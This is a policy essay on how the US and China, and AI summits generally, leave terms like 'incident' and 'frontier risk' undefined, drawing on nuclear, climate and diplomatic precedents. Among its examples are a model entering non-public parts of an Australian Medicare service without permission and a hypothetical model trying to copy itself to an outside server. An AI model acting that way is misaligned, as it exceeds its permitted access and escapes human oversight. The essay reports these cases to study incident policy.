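"Super intelligence" (SI) is President Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, but the State Council kept the ordinary term. The difference is probably just branding, but "super intelligence" is ambiguous because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds human ability. In that sense, the American text might cover no existing model. The term could also have an intermediate meaning that covers only the newest general-purpose systems. A fault in an older program that classifies radar signals would then be an AI incident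 but not an SI incident.

The word "incident" causes more trouble because neither government defined it. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the White House's text lacked a definition. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear what kind of notice each side would give. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) uses the phrase "AI-related incidents", which is a little broader still, since an event can be related to AI without being caused by an AI system.

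American officials have used narrower descriptions elsewhere. According to Stan, the proposal Bessent took to the talks before the summit concerned incidents that count as national security threats. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech on 10 November in which Bessent said the channel was for "serious incidents". EconoTimes reports another version from Bessent, in which a government would notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. The published texts contain none of the limits that distinguish these three triggers, and the Chinese public summary did not list the specific work areas Bessent expected.

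The response is just as undefined. EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. So the governments have named a broad class of events without specifying the hazard, cause, severity or response. They may have agreed on more in private, in which case the channel would work better than the public texts suggest.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Before the meeting, Bessent said it would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing models before release. Afterwards, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he instead described an agreement that no "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". His account in that article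 does not define an incident. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained.

The Shenzhen understanding is close to a red line. In 2024 the two countries accepted that humans must stay in control of nuclear weapons, and the understanding extends that principle to military action more generally. But it has the same weakness as the incident channel, because "involved" describes both an officer who approves a computer's list of targets after twenty seconds and one who spends a day checking it.

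### Three events and one undefined word

The gap matters only if it could lead the two governments to different decisions, and applying the word "incident" to particular events can help show whether it could.

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients, according to EconoTimes. Most people would call this an incident because the model entered without permission, but whether it was serious is debatable. It does not look like a threat to US or Chinese national security. The published texts also leave open whether an event has to affect the other party at all. An American official could reasonably conclude that China had no right to be told about a break-in at an Australian agency, and a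 Chinese official could reply that the same model might enter a Chinese system the next week.

If a company's model tried to copy itself to an outside server during training, but a filter blocked the transfer, engineers shut the model down within an hour and nobody was hurt, officials could disagree about whether this was an "incident". In aviation, the word includes occurrences that could have affected safety even though no accident followed, and a safety engineer would certainly want to record this one. Diplomats more often use the word for something that has happened between states, such as a collision between aircraft. The word is therefore ambiguous as well as vague here, and adding "serious" would not resolve the ambiguity. It might even make things worse, since one official would judge seriousness by the damage done and another by how much damage the filter had prevented.

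A definition shared by two governments does little unless their companies have a reason to apply it. A company would know about a near miss before its government did, and might prefer to keep quiet about a model that interests its competitors.

The most difficult case dates from 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and withheld the methods and the names of the algorithms. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but both brought forward their own move to newer, post-quantum standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed the discovery, according to The Record.

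Few events of 2026 could matter more to another country's security than this discovery, and a definition of "incident" based on potential harm would easily include it. Someone who thinks of an incident as a malfunction would say there was nothing to report, because no model escaped or disobeyed and no network failed. The wording in Xinhua's report, "AI-related incidents", fits somewhat better than "AI incidents", although a discovery is a strange sort of incident under either term.

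This case also shows a limit of the shared-trigger argument. A weakness in another country's codes is valuable to an intelligence service as long as that country does not know about it. The US government could recognize that a discovery met an agreed definition and still decide to say nothing. Precise wording would make that silence easier to condemn if it came to light, but it would not remove the reason for it.

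An event is easier to classify before anyone has an interest in the answer, which is one reason two groups of specialists have put definitions near the start of the work. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, list "shared definitions and taxonomies" first among the four functions of the standing dialogue they propose. The other three are routine information exchange, notification procedures, and consultation after an incident. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* similarly says that the two governments have no shared definitions or procedures "to fall back on" because the threat is new. The signatories of the Paris Declaration have promised to align their incident classes, but neither the United States nor China has signed it.

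### What nuclear notification did with a loose trigger

States have built an alert system for a dangerous technology before. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Within five months, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) negotiated and adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

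Unlike the AI declarations, the convention is binding. It applies when an accident involves one of the listed kinds of facility or activity, a release of radioactive material is occurring or likely, and the accident has led or could lead to a release across a border that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The convention sets no numerical threshold for significance. A government with a leaking reactor therefore has to judge for itself whether the leak matters to its neighbours, which is roughly the judgement that Soviet officials had made badly.

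A notification system can begin without a precise threshold, as this one did, but the negotiators left only the severity of an accident vague. They defined the hazard fairly precisely by listing the facilities and activities covered, from reactors and waste stores to radioactive sources in spacecraft. They were also fairly precise about the response. The state must notify "forthwith", either directly or through the IAEA, and give specified information, including the time, place and nature of the accident. Each party must also name a point of contact. The published US and Chinese texts on AI settle neither the hazard nor the response.

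A precise scale of severity came later, in 1990, when the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). It runs from level 1 to level 7, with each level about ten times as severe as the one below. Events at levels 1 to 3 are incidents, and those at levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Assessors consider harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers inside a facility, and the failure of safety measures even where no harm followed.

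The last of these, called defence in depth, puts near misses on the scale. A near-accident at a power station with no safety provisions left counts as level 3, even though nobody has been exposed to anything. An equivalent rule for AI would classify the blocked attempt at self-copying by how many safeguards still stood between the model and the outside world.

INES is a tool for communicating the significance of an event. It did not replace the convention's trigger, and there is good reason to keep the two separate. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japanese authorities first rated it at level 4, then raised it to 5, and did not raise it to 7 until a month after the earthquake. The definitions were detailed, but officials did not yet know how much radioactive material had escaped. If Japan's duty to warn its neighbours had depended on a level 7 rating, the warning would have come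 far too late. A trigger that includes what "may" happen can work on the first day, when careful classification is impossible.

So the nuclear precedent supports precise definitions less directly than it might seem. States can start with a loose severity test if they specify what kinds of events they mean and whom to call, and they can add a scale once they have experience. But a loose test is riskier for AI than for reactors, because other countries can detect radioactivity that crosses their borders, as the Swedes did, while a blocked escape inside a company's data centre leaves no trace abroad. If the government concerned wrongly decides that the event was not significant, nobody else is likely to find out.

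### Judgement, trust and silence below the line

Sceptics can answer that a channel depends on judgement and trust, and that officials who know each other will call without consulting a definition. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow had no list of qualifying events. The two governments created it for use "in time of emergency" and left it to their leaders to recognise one. The hotline solved the problem of slow communication. Lawfare, which has published a proposal for an AI hotline, recalls that during the Cuban missile crisis the Soviet embassy in Washington relied on a telegraph runner to send its messages.

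The record of US–Chinese hotlines strengthens this reply. According to the post on a communication channel, calls went unanswered after the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001, and China left a defence telephone link unused during the 2023 balloon dispute. Beijing had no doubt that the embassy bombing was an incident, but the channel still failed because one side did not want to talk.

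Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two capitals "need a habit of talking". The analysts CBS News cites also valued the September summit mainly for setting up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. On this view, a long negotiation over the word "incident" might do harm if it delayed the first calls.

A strict trigger may also give officials an excuse not to report incidents that fall below it. Suppose the two governments agreed to report any AI intrusion that causes more than ten million dollars of damage. An official who learns of a strange intrusion that caused nine million could feel justified in staying quiet, even if the way the model got in was alarming. Without a figure, the same official might have felt obliged to report it. Companies would also have a reason to produce low damage estimates. Under a vague standard, the other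 government could at least complain that any worrying event should have prompted a warning.

These are good objections to relying on definitions alone, but they do not show that a channel works as well without them. The 1963 hotline was for leaders who both knew that a crisis was under way. An alert channel is also meant to carry news that the other side does not have, so a duty officer may have to decide whether a blocked escape is serious enough to wake a minister. Trust between leaders is of limited help with that decision. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* makes the same point about institutions, arguing that where no agency can evaluate models and define thresholds, endorsement by leaders yields "a channel rather than a process".

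Requiring notification above the threshold and welcoming it below would also partly remedy the problem of silence. The nuclear convention already works this way. It does not require states to report every nuclear accident, but they may report others voluntarily, and the five recognised nuclear powers have said they will also report accidents with nuclear weapons. Godek and Elmgren's separation of routine information-sharing from formal notification would do something similar for AI. The official with the nine-million-dollar intrusion could then mention it routinely without declaring an emergency.

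No one yet knows how far Washington and Beijing disagree about the word, but it would not be hard to find out. Officials on each side could separately mark, on the same list of fifty past and imagined events, which ones they would report and which they would expect to hear about, then compare answers. If the answers mostly matched, the two governments could rely on judgement for now. Otherwise, the mismatches would be the cases a definition needs to settle.

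## The case for broad wording

The case for broad wording starts with the risk that American and Chinese officials would compare their lists of reportable events, find too many mismatches, and sign nothing. Supporters can argue that broad wording lets rivals sign together, that states can agree on a phrase now and settle its content later, and that the most useful products of a summit are institutions, which can start work without a definition. Some also argue that general rules last longer than specific ones.

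### Rivals signing the same text

Diplomats use the term "constructive ambiguity" for wording left open on purpose so that parties who disagree can all sign. A famous example is Resolution 242, which the UN Security Council adopted in November 1967, a few months after Israel captured land from Egypt, Jordan and Syria. The English text calls for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Because it omits "the" before "territories", Israel could read it as meaning some of the land, while Arab governments read it as meaning all of it. Adding either "some" or "all" would probably have lost one side's support. The Center for Israel Education's *Constructive Ambiguity in Middle East Peacemaking* describes how such wording lets parties agree while keeping their "original, contradictory positions".

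Negotiators can also be exact about the facts and leave only the consequences open. In its first reports on Iran's nuclear programme in 2003, the IAEA wrote that Iran had "failed to meet its obligations" under its safeguards agreement, and avoided the word "noncompliance". Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, explains in Program on Negotiation's *Negotiation in International Relations* that member states disagreed about whether a formal finding of noncompliance would oblige the agency's board to report Iran to the Security Council, and that the word could have derailed talks with Iran. The replacement phrase was no vaguer about what Iran had done. An AI declaration could likewise describe a dangerous capability exactly and leave governments to decide later what to do about it. The need to keep rivals together therefore does not by itself justify vagueness about the hazard.

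Several experts praised the Bletchley Declaration for the range of countries it brought together. Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, noted that China, the EU and the United States had signed the same text when they seemed to agree on very little else. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, thought the declaration showed "far more room for agreement than is often perceived". The broad wording probably helped, because a government worried about engineered viruses and one worried about uncontrollable machines could both accept "catastrophic" harm without agreeing which was more likely. Hall and Ray suspected that "nebulous long-term risks" unite countries more easily than present disputes over matters such as copyright and election disinformation. They meant this partly as a criticism of the summit's agenda, but it also supports the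 argument that broad wording helps more countries take part.

The clearest example of a deliberately brief statement on AI came from outside government. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a 22-word statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told The New York Times that a long menu of proposed interventions would have diluted the message. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Those three executives had not signed an open letter two months earlier that asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

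The pause letter eventually collected over 30,000 names, far more than the short statement, so brevity widened the range of signatories but did not increase their number. The comparison is also imperfect because company heads had commercial reasons to refuse a pause, however it was worded. The short statement is specific about severity, since "extinction" is about as clear a measure as anyone could choose. But it leaves out how AI would cause extinction and what anyone should do about it, which the signatories disagreed on most.

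One objection to broad wording is that signatories may agree only on the words. Israel and its neighbours still dispute Resolution 242 after 59 years. Troitskiy argues in *When is 'Enough' Enough?* that ambiguity can help negotiators close a deal, and one of his cases is the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine then argued for seven years about the order of the steps, until Russia abandoned the agreements and invaded in 2022. Clearer wording might not have prevented the war, since the two governments wanted incompatible things, but the agreements had not settled their dispute.

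Ambiguity seems to work best when what the parties need to do together does not depend on the disputed point. Governments can stop shooting, or meet again next year, while disagreeing about what a sentence means. But they cannot run an alert channel while disagreeing about the word a duty officer must use to decide when to call.

### Vagueness when states do not know each other's capacity

Kassab and Zaki (2020), in *Agree to Disagree?*, give the participation argument a mathematical form. They want to explain why states write vague environmental treaties, and their answer is that governments do not know how well the others can carry out what they promise. The model rests on these assumptions:

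- Each country chooses a level of effort, p, and achieves a cut in pollution of p + λ. The term λ is its institutional capacity, meaning how well its administration turns a policy into results. During the negotiations, only the country itself knows its λ.
- All countries gain the same benefit, b, from each unit of pollution that anyone cuts. Effort costs ½cp², so each further step costs more than the last.
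- A country acting alone chooses an effort of b/c. If n countries cooperated fully, each would choose nb/c, because each would count the benefit to the others.
- Negotiators first settle how precise the text will be, on a scale, a, from 0 to 1. Each government then proposes a policy, and its voters or legislature decide whether to ratify.
- A government that falls short suffers only in reputation. It suffers more under a precise text, because others can see the shortfall.

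A government that wants to please its own voters but also cares about its reputation abroad, with weight r, will then propose an effort of

p = (1 − γ)(b/c) + γ(nb/c) − γλ, where γ = ar/(1 + ar)

The term γ measures how strongly the agreement pulls a country away from what it would have done alone. If the text is completely vague, a and γ are both zero, and every country acts as it would have without an agreement. A government that gives both concerns equal weight (r = 1) has a γ of one half under a completely precise text, so if its capacity is average, it moves halfway towards full cooperation.

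A country that joins loses something by adopting a policy that does not suit it best, but it also gains, because each new member raises the standard for all the others. In the model, doubling γ doubles this gain but quadruples the loss. For a given number of members, greater precision therefore drives away the countries that the common standard fits worst.

How vagueness affects total membership depends on the negotiating countries' capacities. If capacities are spread evenly from low to high, or most countries have little capacity, vagueness brings in more members. If most have moderate or high capacity, Kassab and Zaki find that precision can attract members, because each country expects the others to comply and has a reason to help set a higher standard. The journal version, Kassab and Zaki (2025), keeps both findings and concludes that the trade-off between precision and participation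 exists only in the first two cases.

The finding that precision attracts members is more fragile than the case for vagueness in a mixed group, because it needs a stronger bandwagon effect. The equations produce it only if each additional expected member draws in more than one other. Membership is then at a tipping point, where one unexpected refusal could set off many more.

Kassab and Zaki also tested the model on five ozone and climate agreements and found that countries were less likely to ratify the vaguer ones. This is weak evidence against broad wording, because they calculated each country's vagueness score from the agreements it had ratified, so the score already contains the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Most of the earlier studies they review point the other way. Bernauer and colleagues, for instance, compared 211 environmental treaties and found that precise obligations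 deterred participation, although clauses on monitoring and enforcement did not. One exception is the Montreal Protocol on ozone. It is among the most precise of the five agreements, yet every UN member has ratified it, perhaps because it offers developing countries money to comply.

For AI, capacity would include the ability to test a frontier system, which few governments have. The model therefore supports broad wording for a gathering such as New Delhi, whose 90 signatory states differ enormously in their ability to run such tests. It gives less support to broad wording among a few states that all have competent testing institutes.

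The model also explains vagueness between strong and weak states better than vagueness between rivals, because it assumes that every country wants the common good equally. Washington and Beijing have different interests, and perhaps different views of how likely the dangers are. The model also implies a trade-off between participation and effect, since a completely vague text changes nobody's conduct, however many countries sign it.

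### From "dangerous" to two degrees

A broad text might still be worth having if states fill it in later. International climate law developed this way, though it took a long time. Article 2 of the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* set the aim of preventing "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", but gave no temperature or concentration at which interference becomes dangerous. It did say that ecosystems should have time to adapt, that food production should not be threatened and that economic development should be able to continue sustainably. This is more guidance than the Bletchley governments gave on what they meant by "catastrophic".

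Gao, Gao and Zhang (2017), in *The 2 °C Global Temperature Target*, trace how a number replaced the phrase:

| Year | Text | What governments wrote | Years since 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Framework convention | Prevent "dangerous" interference | 0 |
| 1996 | EU Council decision | Warming should not exceed 2°C | 4 |
| 2009 | Copenhagen Accord | 2°C, in a text that some parties did not accept | 17 |
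| 2010 | Cancún Agreements | Below 2°C, with a later review of 1.5°C | 18 |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement | "Well below" 2°C, with efforts towards 1.5°C | 23 |

Governments took 18 years to agree on a numerical temperature limit and 23 to put one in a treaty. Even then, the limit's status was not fully settled. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice treated 1.5°C as the primary agreed goal under the Paris Agreement, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025).

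Ignorance explains only part of the delay. Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014) recounts that researchers at the Stockholm Environment Institute proposed a limit of 2°C in 1990, while warning that damage might accelerate beyond 1°C. But researchers still had not agreed on a limit by 2005, when the review *Article 2 of the UNFCCC* found that examples of dangerous change implied limits anywhere from 1 to 4°C. At the G8 summit in 2008, American diplomats reportedly had references to 2°C removed from a draft.

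The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, never defined "dangerous". Its scientists could estimate how many species or how much coastline the world would lose at each temperature, but they regarded the acceptable amount of loss as a value judgement for governments. According to Gao and colleagues, the subject was still so sensitive in 2014 that the panel dropped a text box on Article 2 from its main report. Governments that leave scientists to define "severe" AI risk may likewise receive only estimates, and be asked to decide for themselves what counts as severe.

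The convention's vague phrase still gave the IPCC a question to work on, and the convention brought governments together every year to discuss it. Governments also acted before they had a definition. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, they set numerical limits on rich countries' emissions without mentioning two degrees. A number in the 1992 text might also have kept some governments out and left no convention at all.

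The best reply to the sequence argument is that governments may not have that much time with AI. The eighteen-year climate timetable, counted from Bletchley, would end in 2041. *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023) reports that a well-regarded industry delegate at the summit suggested that systems emerging between 2025 and 2030 could behave in ways that people would struggle to control. If so, governments following the climate timetable would define the danger at least eleven years after it arrived. Delay did harm in the climate case too. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the UN Environment Programme called a temporary breach of 1.5°C "inevitable" after decades of insufficient action. However, the cause was governments' failure to cut emissions, which continued after they had agreed on the number.

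A broad text can lead to a precise one in less than eighteen years. States adopted the vague Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and the precise Montreal Protocol only two years later. The nuclear agencies took four years to add a severity scale to the loosely worded notification convention of 1986. In both cases governments were responding to visible damage, first a hole in the ozone layer and then an exploded reactor.

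Broad wording also needs an arrangement that obliges signatories to return to it, which AI declarations lack. In the climate case, it helped that the 1992 convention brought its parties back to the same sentence each year. AI summits have had a different host each time, and each host has been free to change the subject. Ministers in Seoul began to make the Bletchley text more specific within seven months, by promising thresholds, but the next two summits dropped the matter.

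### What followed Bletchley

The AI safety institutes and the international scientific panel are the strongest evidence that a loosely worded summit can achieve something. The United Kingdom and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and other countries later founded their own. Participants also backed a scientific assessment led by Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the full report in January 2025, and a second edition in February 2026. Cuéllar called the summit "a major diplomatic achievement" and said the scientific panel was even more important than the institutes. He had an interest in the outcome as president of the Carnegie Endowment, whose staff had advised the British government on the institute and argued for the panel.

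The timing makes it unlikely that the declaration's wording produced these institutions. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the British institute and proposed the expert panel in a speech on 26 October 2023, six days before the declaration came out. Britain also had a Frontier AI Taskforce already, which the institute could build on. In the declaration, governments did resolve to support a network of scientific research on frontier safety, and the report fits that purpose, but they did not mention a safety institute.

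The meeting itself is a better explanation. A summit gives its host a deadline for an announcement and gives visiting governments a reason to match it. It also introduces people to each other. Many of the digital policy ministers were the first in their countries to hold the post, and Cuéllar thought the relationships formed around the summit were "arguably just as consequential" as the commitments. Broad wording may have contributed indirectly by making it easier for many governments to attend and leave with a success.

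Institutions can also begin without any text that names a risk. The leaders who met in Seoul named no hazard in their declaration, but they backed cooperation among safety institutes, which became an international network later that year. The Paris summit of 2025 produced observatories on energy and work, though its statement contained almost nothing about frontier danger. Governments can also found institutions when their wording is precise. The UN climate secretariat's summary, *The Cancun Agreements at a glance*, lists a new Green Climate Fund and a Technology Mechanism alongside the two-degree limit. These cases show that summits can be useful, but they are poor evidence for either broad or precise wording.

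A more modest version of the argument still holds. Negotiators have limited time, and if they spend a week defining "severe", they have less time to work on a research network. Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly welcomed the Bletchley text as an important step, to be judged by the concrete measures that followed. He hoped countries would agree at the next summit on standards and monitoring, including which standards had to be international and which each country could set for itself.

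According to Cuéllar, leaders at Bletchley used their final closed session to discuss how to define the thresholds of capability or complexity that make a system dangerous. They could have asked the new testing institutes to propose thresholds by a fixed date. Without such an instruction, an institute can report that a model has become better at designing pathogens, but it has no authority to say that the model has crossed a line governments agreed on.

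## Objections to singling out frontier risks

Supporters of precise wording and supporters of broad wording both assume that frontier risks deserve their own passage and that governments should write it together. Many civil-society groups and some politicians oppose a separate passage because they think it draws attention away from the harm that AI already does to rights, work and information. The Trump administration rejects the idea of shared global rules. In the view of both sets of critics, a more precise definition of frontier risk could make things worse.

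### The complaint at Bletchley

Two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent an open letter to Rishi Sunak. The signatories included the British and American trade union federations, Amnesty International and Mozilla. According to *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), they called the summit a "closed door event" that was "overly focused on speculation" about remote dangers. Their examples were workers fired by an algorithm, borrowers profiled by postcode, and people living under biometric surveillance. They also objected that the companies building frontier systems were helping to write the rules for those systems. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, raised the same concern at the summit. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), she warned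 leaders against "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors".

The declaration did not satisfy these critics. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, told The Next Web (2023) that job automation, discrimination and environmental damage were more urgent but outside the summit's scope. Elena Simperl, a computer scientist quoted in City A.M.'s *AI*, welcomed China's signature but regretted the emphasis on frontier models over systems that had been doing harm for a decade.

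Amnesty International's complaint was partly about precision. In *AI Summit's Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*, it called the governments' mention of human rights "lip service" because they had not referred to their existing obligations under human rights law. On this view, a declaration should be exact about harms that the law already defines.

Few of these critics asked governments to ignore frontier risks. Twelve civil-society participants in the summit signed CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), which called for regulation of the "full range of risks", starting with enforcing existing laws. They also wanted independent testing at every stage of development, which would help with frontier risks too. One signatory was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. Computer Weekly reported that Sunak defended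 the summit's focus by saying existential risk was nothing to lose sleep over yet but would have "incredibly serious" consequences if it materialised.

Critics of singling out frontier risks have some reason to fear a precise list more than a vague one. If governments agree on how much help with making a pathogen is too much, a testing institute has something to measure and a finance ministry has a reason to fund the tests. Nobody has a comparable duty to find out whether hiring software rejects older applicants if the same governments leave "fairness" undefined. A passing emphasis at one summit could therefore lead to budgets and careers that are harder to undo than the emphasis itself.

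### Whether one risk displaces another

The crowding-out argument is a causal claim, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) criticizes it step by step. One version holds that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then distract people from present harms such as discrimination. But ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the worry about existential risk. Even if the talk did increase investment, it would not follow that anyone paid less attention to discrimination.

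*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) describes a "visibility gap" between real consequences and speculative risks at the UK summit and in the G7's work on AI. The review covers 167 papers and sorts the harms into 14 categories, which shows that governments had plenty of research on present harms to draw on. But it does not test whether attention to frontier risks led them to neglect that research.

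The best experiments are in Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Across three studies, Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned 10,800 people to read five news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, and how much impact each would have. If existential risk distracts from immediate harms, people who read about it should rate those harms lower than people who read nothing.

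| Study | Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Effect of existential-risk news | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (US) | Capability | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| 2 (US and UK) | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 2 (US and UK) | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 3 (US) | Capability | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 (US) | Capability | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 (US) | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
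| 3 (US) | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference, and the adjustment allows for the number of tests. Only one result has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it is in the opposite direction from what the distraction argument predicts. The only fall, in Study 2, has a p-value just above the threshold, and it did not recur in the larger Study 3. Half of Study 2's participants were British and all of Study 3's were American, so a small effect in Britain remains possible.

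These results are strong evidence against the idea that members of the public can worry about only one kind of AI risk, but they are much weaker evidence about governments. A reader can take on a new worry without dropping another, whereas a two-day summit has a fixed number of sessions and a ministry has a fixed staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, therefore treats the effects on agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention as open questions.

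Within a single meeting, crowding out is almost true by definition, since Wachter's subjects were not on the agenda. It is less clear that governments did less about those subjects elsewhere. In the same week, President Biden issued an executive order on AI, and Vice President Kamala Harris stressed misinformation and discrimination while in Britain for the summit. A proper test would compare government spending and enforcement on present harms before and after governments took up frontier risks.

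### What changed in New Delhi

The later summits also provide a rough test of whether frontier risks had drawn attention away from present harms. To some extent, present harms did receive more attention once frontier risks were removed. According to the AFP report in Free Malaysia Today, participants in New Delhi discussed job losses, online abuse and the electricity that data centres use, and their declaration supports retraining workers and developing energy-efficient systems. NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* also describes the host's effort to bring Latin America and Africa into a conversation that the United States and China had dominated.

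For poorer countries, which countries a declaration considers may matter as much as which risks it names. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither talk of extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms adequately describes what AI may do in the global South. It cites misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate today's language models.

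Yet the New Delhi participants also dropped information integrity, a present harm that the 2025 Paris text had kept. Kak, who had criticised the narrow agenda at Bletchley, dismissed New Delhi's broad one as "another round of generic voluntary promises" and took American support as a sign that the industry approved of it. The Bletchley governments had emphasised the frontier but also named fairness, bias and privacy. Present harms and frontier risks may therefore compete for attention less with each other than with growth and adoption. A handful of summits with different hosts is weak evidence for this, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with a simple trade-off between the two.

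### Separate texts for separate risks

Governments can also answer the critics by addressing different risks in different texts. They did this at Bletchley, where they welcomed work on rights, bias and data protection "in existing fora and other relevant initiatives" (text published by the UK government). Less than a year later, the Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature. In 2026, Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom endorsed both the broad New Delhi text and the frontier declaration that the Dutch government published in November.

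Treating frontier risks separately from other AI harms makes definitions easier to draft. A severity threshold of a thousand deaths might suit a text about engineered pandemics, but in a general text on AI it would imply that wrongful dismissal and false arrest do not matter. The two subjects also require different experts, and employment lawyers do not need access to classified research on pathogens.

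The weakness of separate texts is that one may have an institute and a budget behind it while the other has only a paragraph. A small government may also lack the officials to follow both. Some dangers belong in both texts. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's present social and political harms can magnify existential risks. The OpenAI model that entered an Australian Medicare service in June 2026 raised questions of both control and privacy.

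Even so, the crowding-out argument is a better reason to fund work on both kinds of harm than to leave frontier risks undefined. A vague passage on frontier risks takes up as much of a summit's time as a precise one. It may take up more, because a host can stretch "frontier risk" to cover whatever is in the news. A clear definition also shows which harms still need a text of their own.

### The American rejection of global rules

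Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, gave the fullest account of the American position in New Delhi in February 2026. He rejected global governance outright and argued that governance must be local because it concerns the needs of particular people. *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) also claims that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. The civil-society critics had likewise called frontier risks speculative and complained that big companies benefited. But they concluded that governments should regulate existing systems more, while Kratsios wanted governments to speed up adoption.

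President Trump repeated the rejection at the UN on 22 September, opposing any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" for AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). About twenty countries had issued their call for an international institution the day before. Hallas (2026) reported in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* that the United States did not join the call.

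At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called AI, which he prefers to call "SI", "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that need careful management. Reports differ on what he said next. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House pool reports, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) says, in Turkish, that he opposed "globalist regulation".

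The difference matters because "robust" would cover a strict American law and "globalist" would not. The two words sound alike, but "globalist" seems the likelier reading because it fits the UN speech better and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) also describes his target as global regulation. However, he added that he opposed "anything to control and stifle SI", which is not limited to global rules.

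### How a definition becomes a rule

Kratsios told other governments that putting their people first does not mean joining efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". On this view, a vague declaration is merely symbolic, and making it more precise could bring it closer to sacrificing self-determination. A rule has to identify the models it covers and the point at which it applies, and an agreed definition settles much of this in advance.

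If the leaders who signed the September call had specified the capability thresholds at which states should meet, a foreign parliament could copy those thresholds into a licensing law, or a court could use them to judge whether a developer had been careless. A later summit could replace "meet" with "stop training". None of this would require American consent, but it would affect American companies that sell abroad. The worry that a declaration's terms could become binding is reasonable, because ideas in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights later became treaty obligations.

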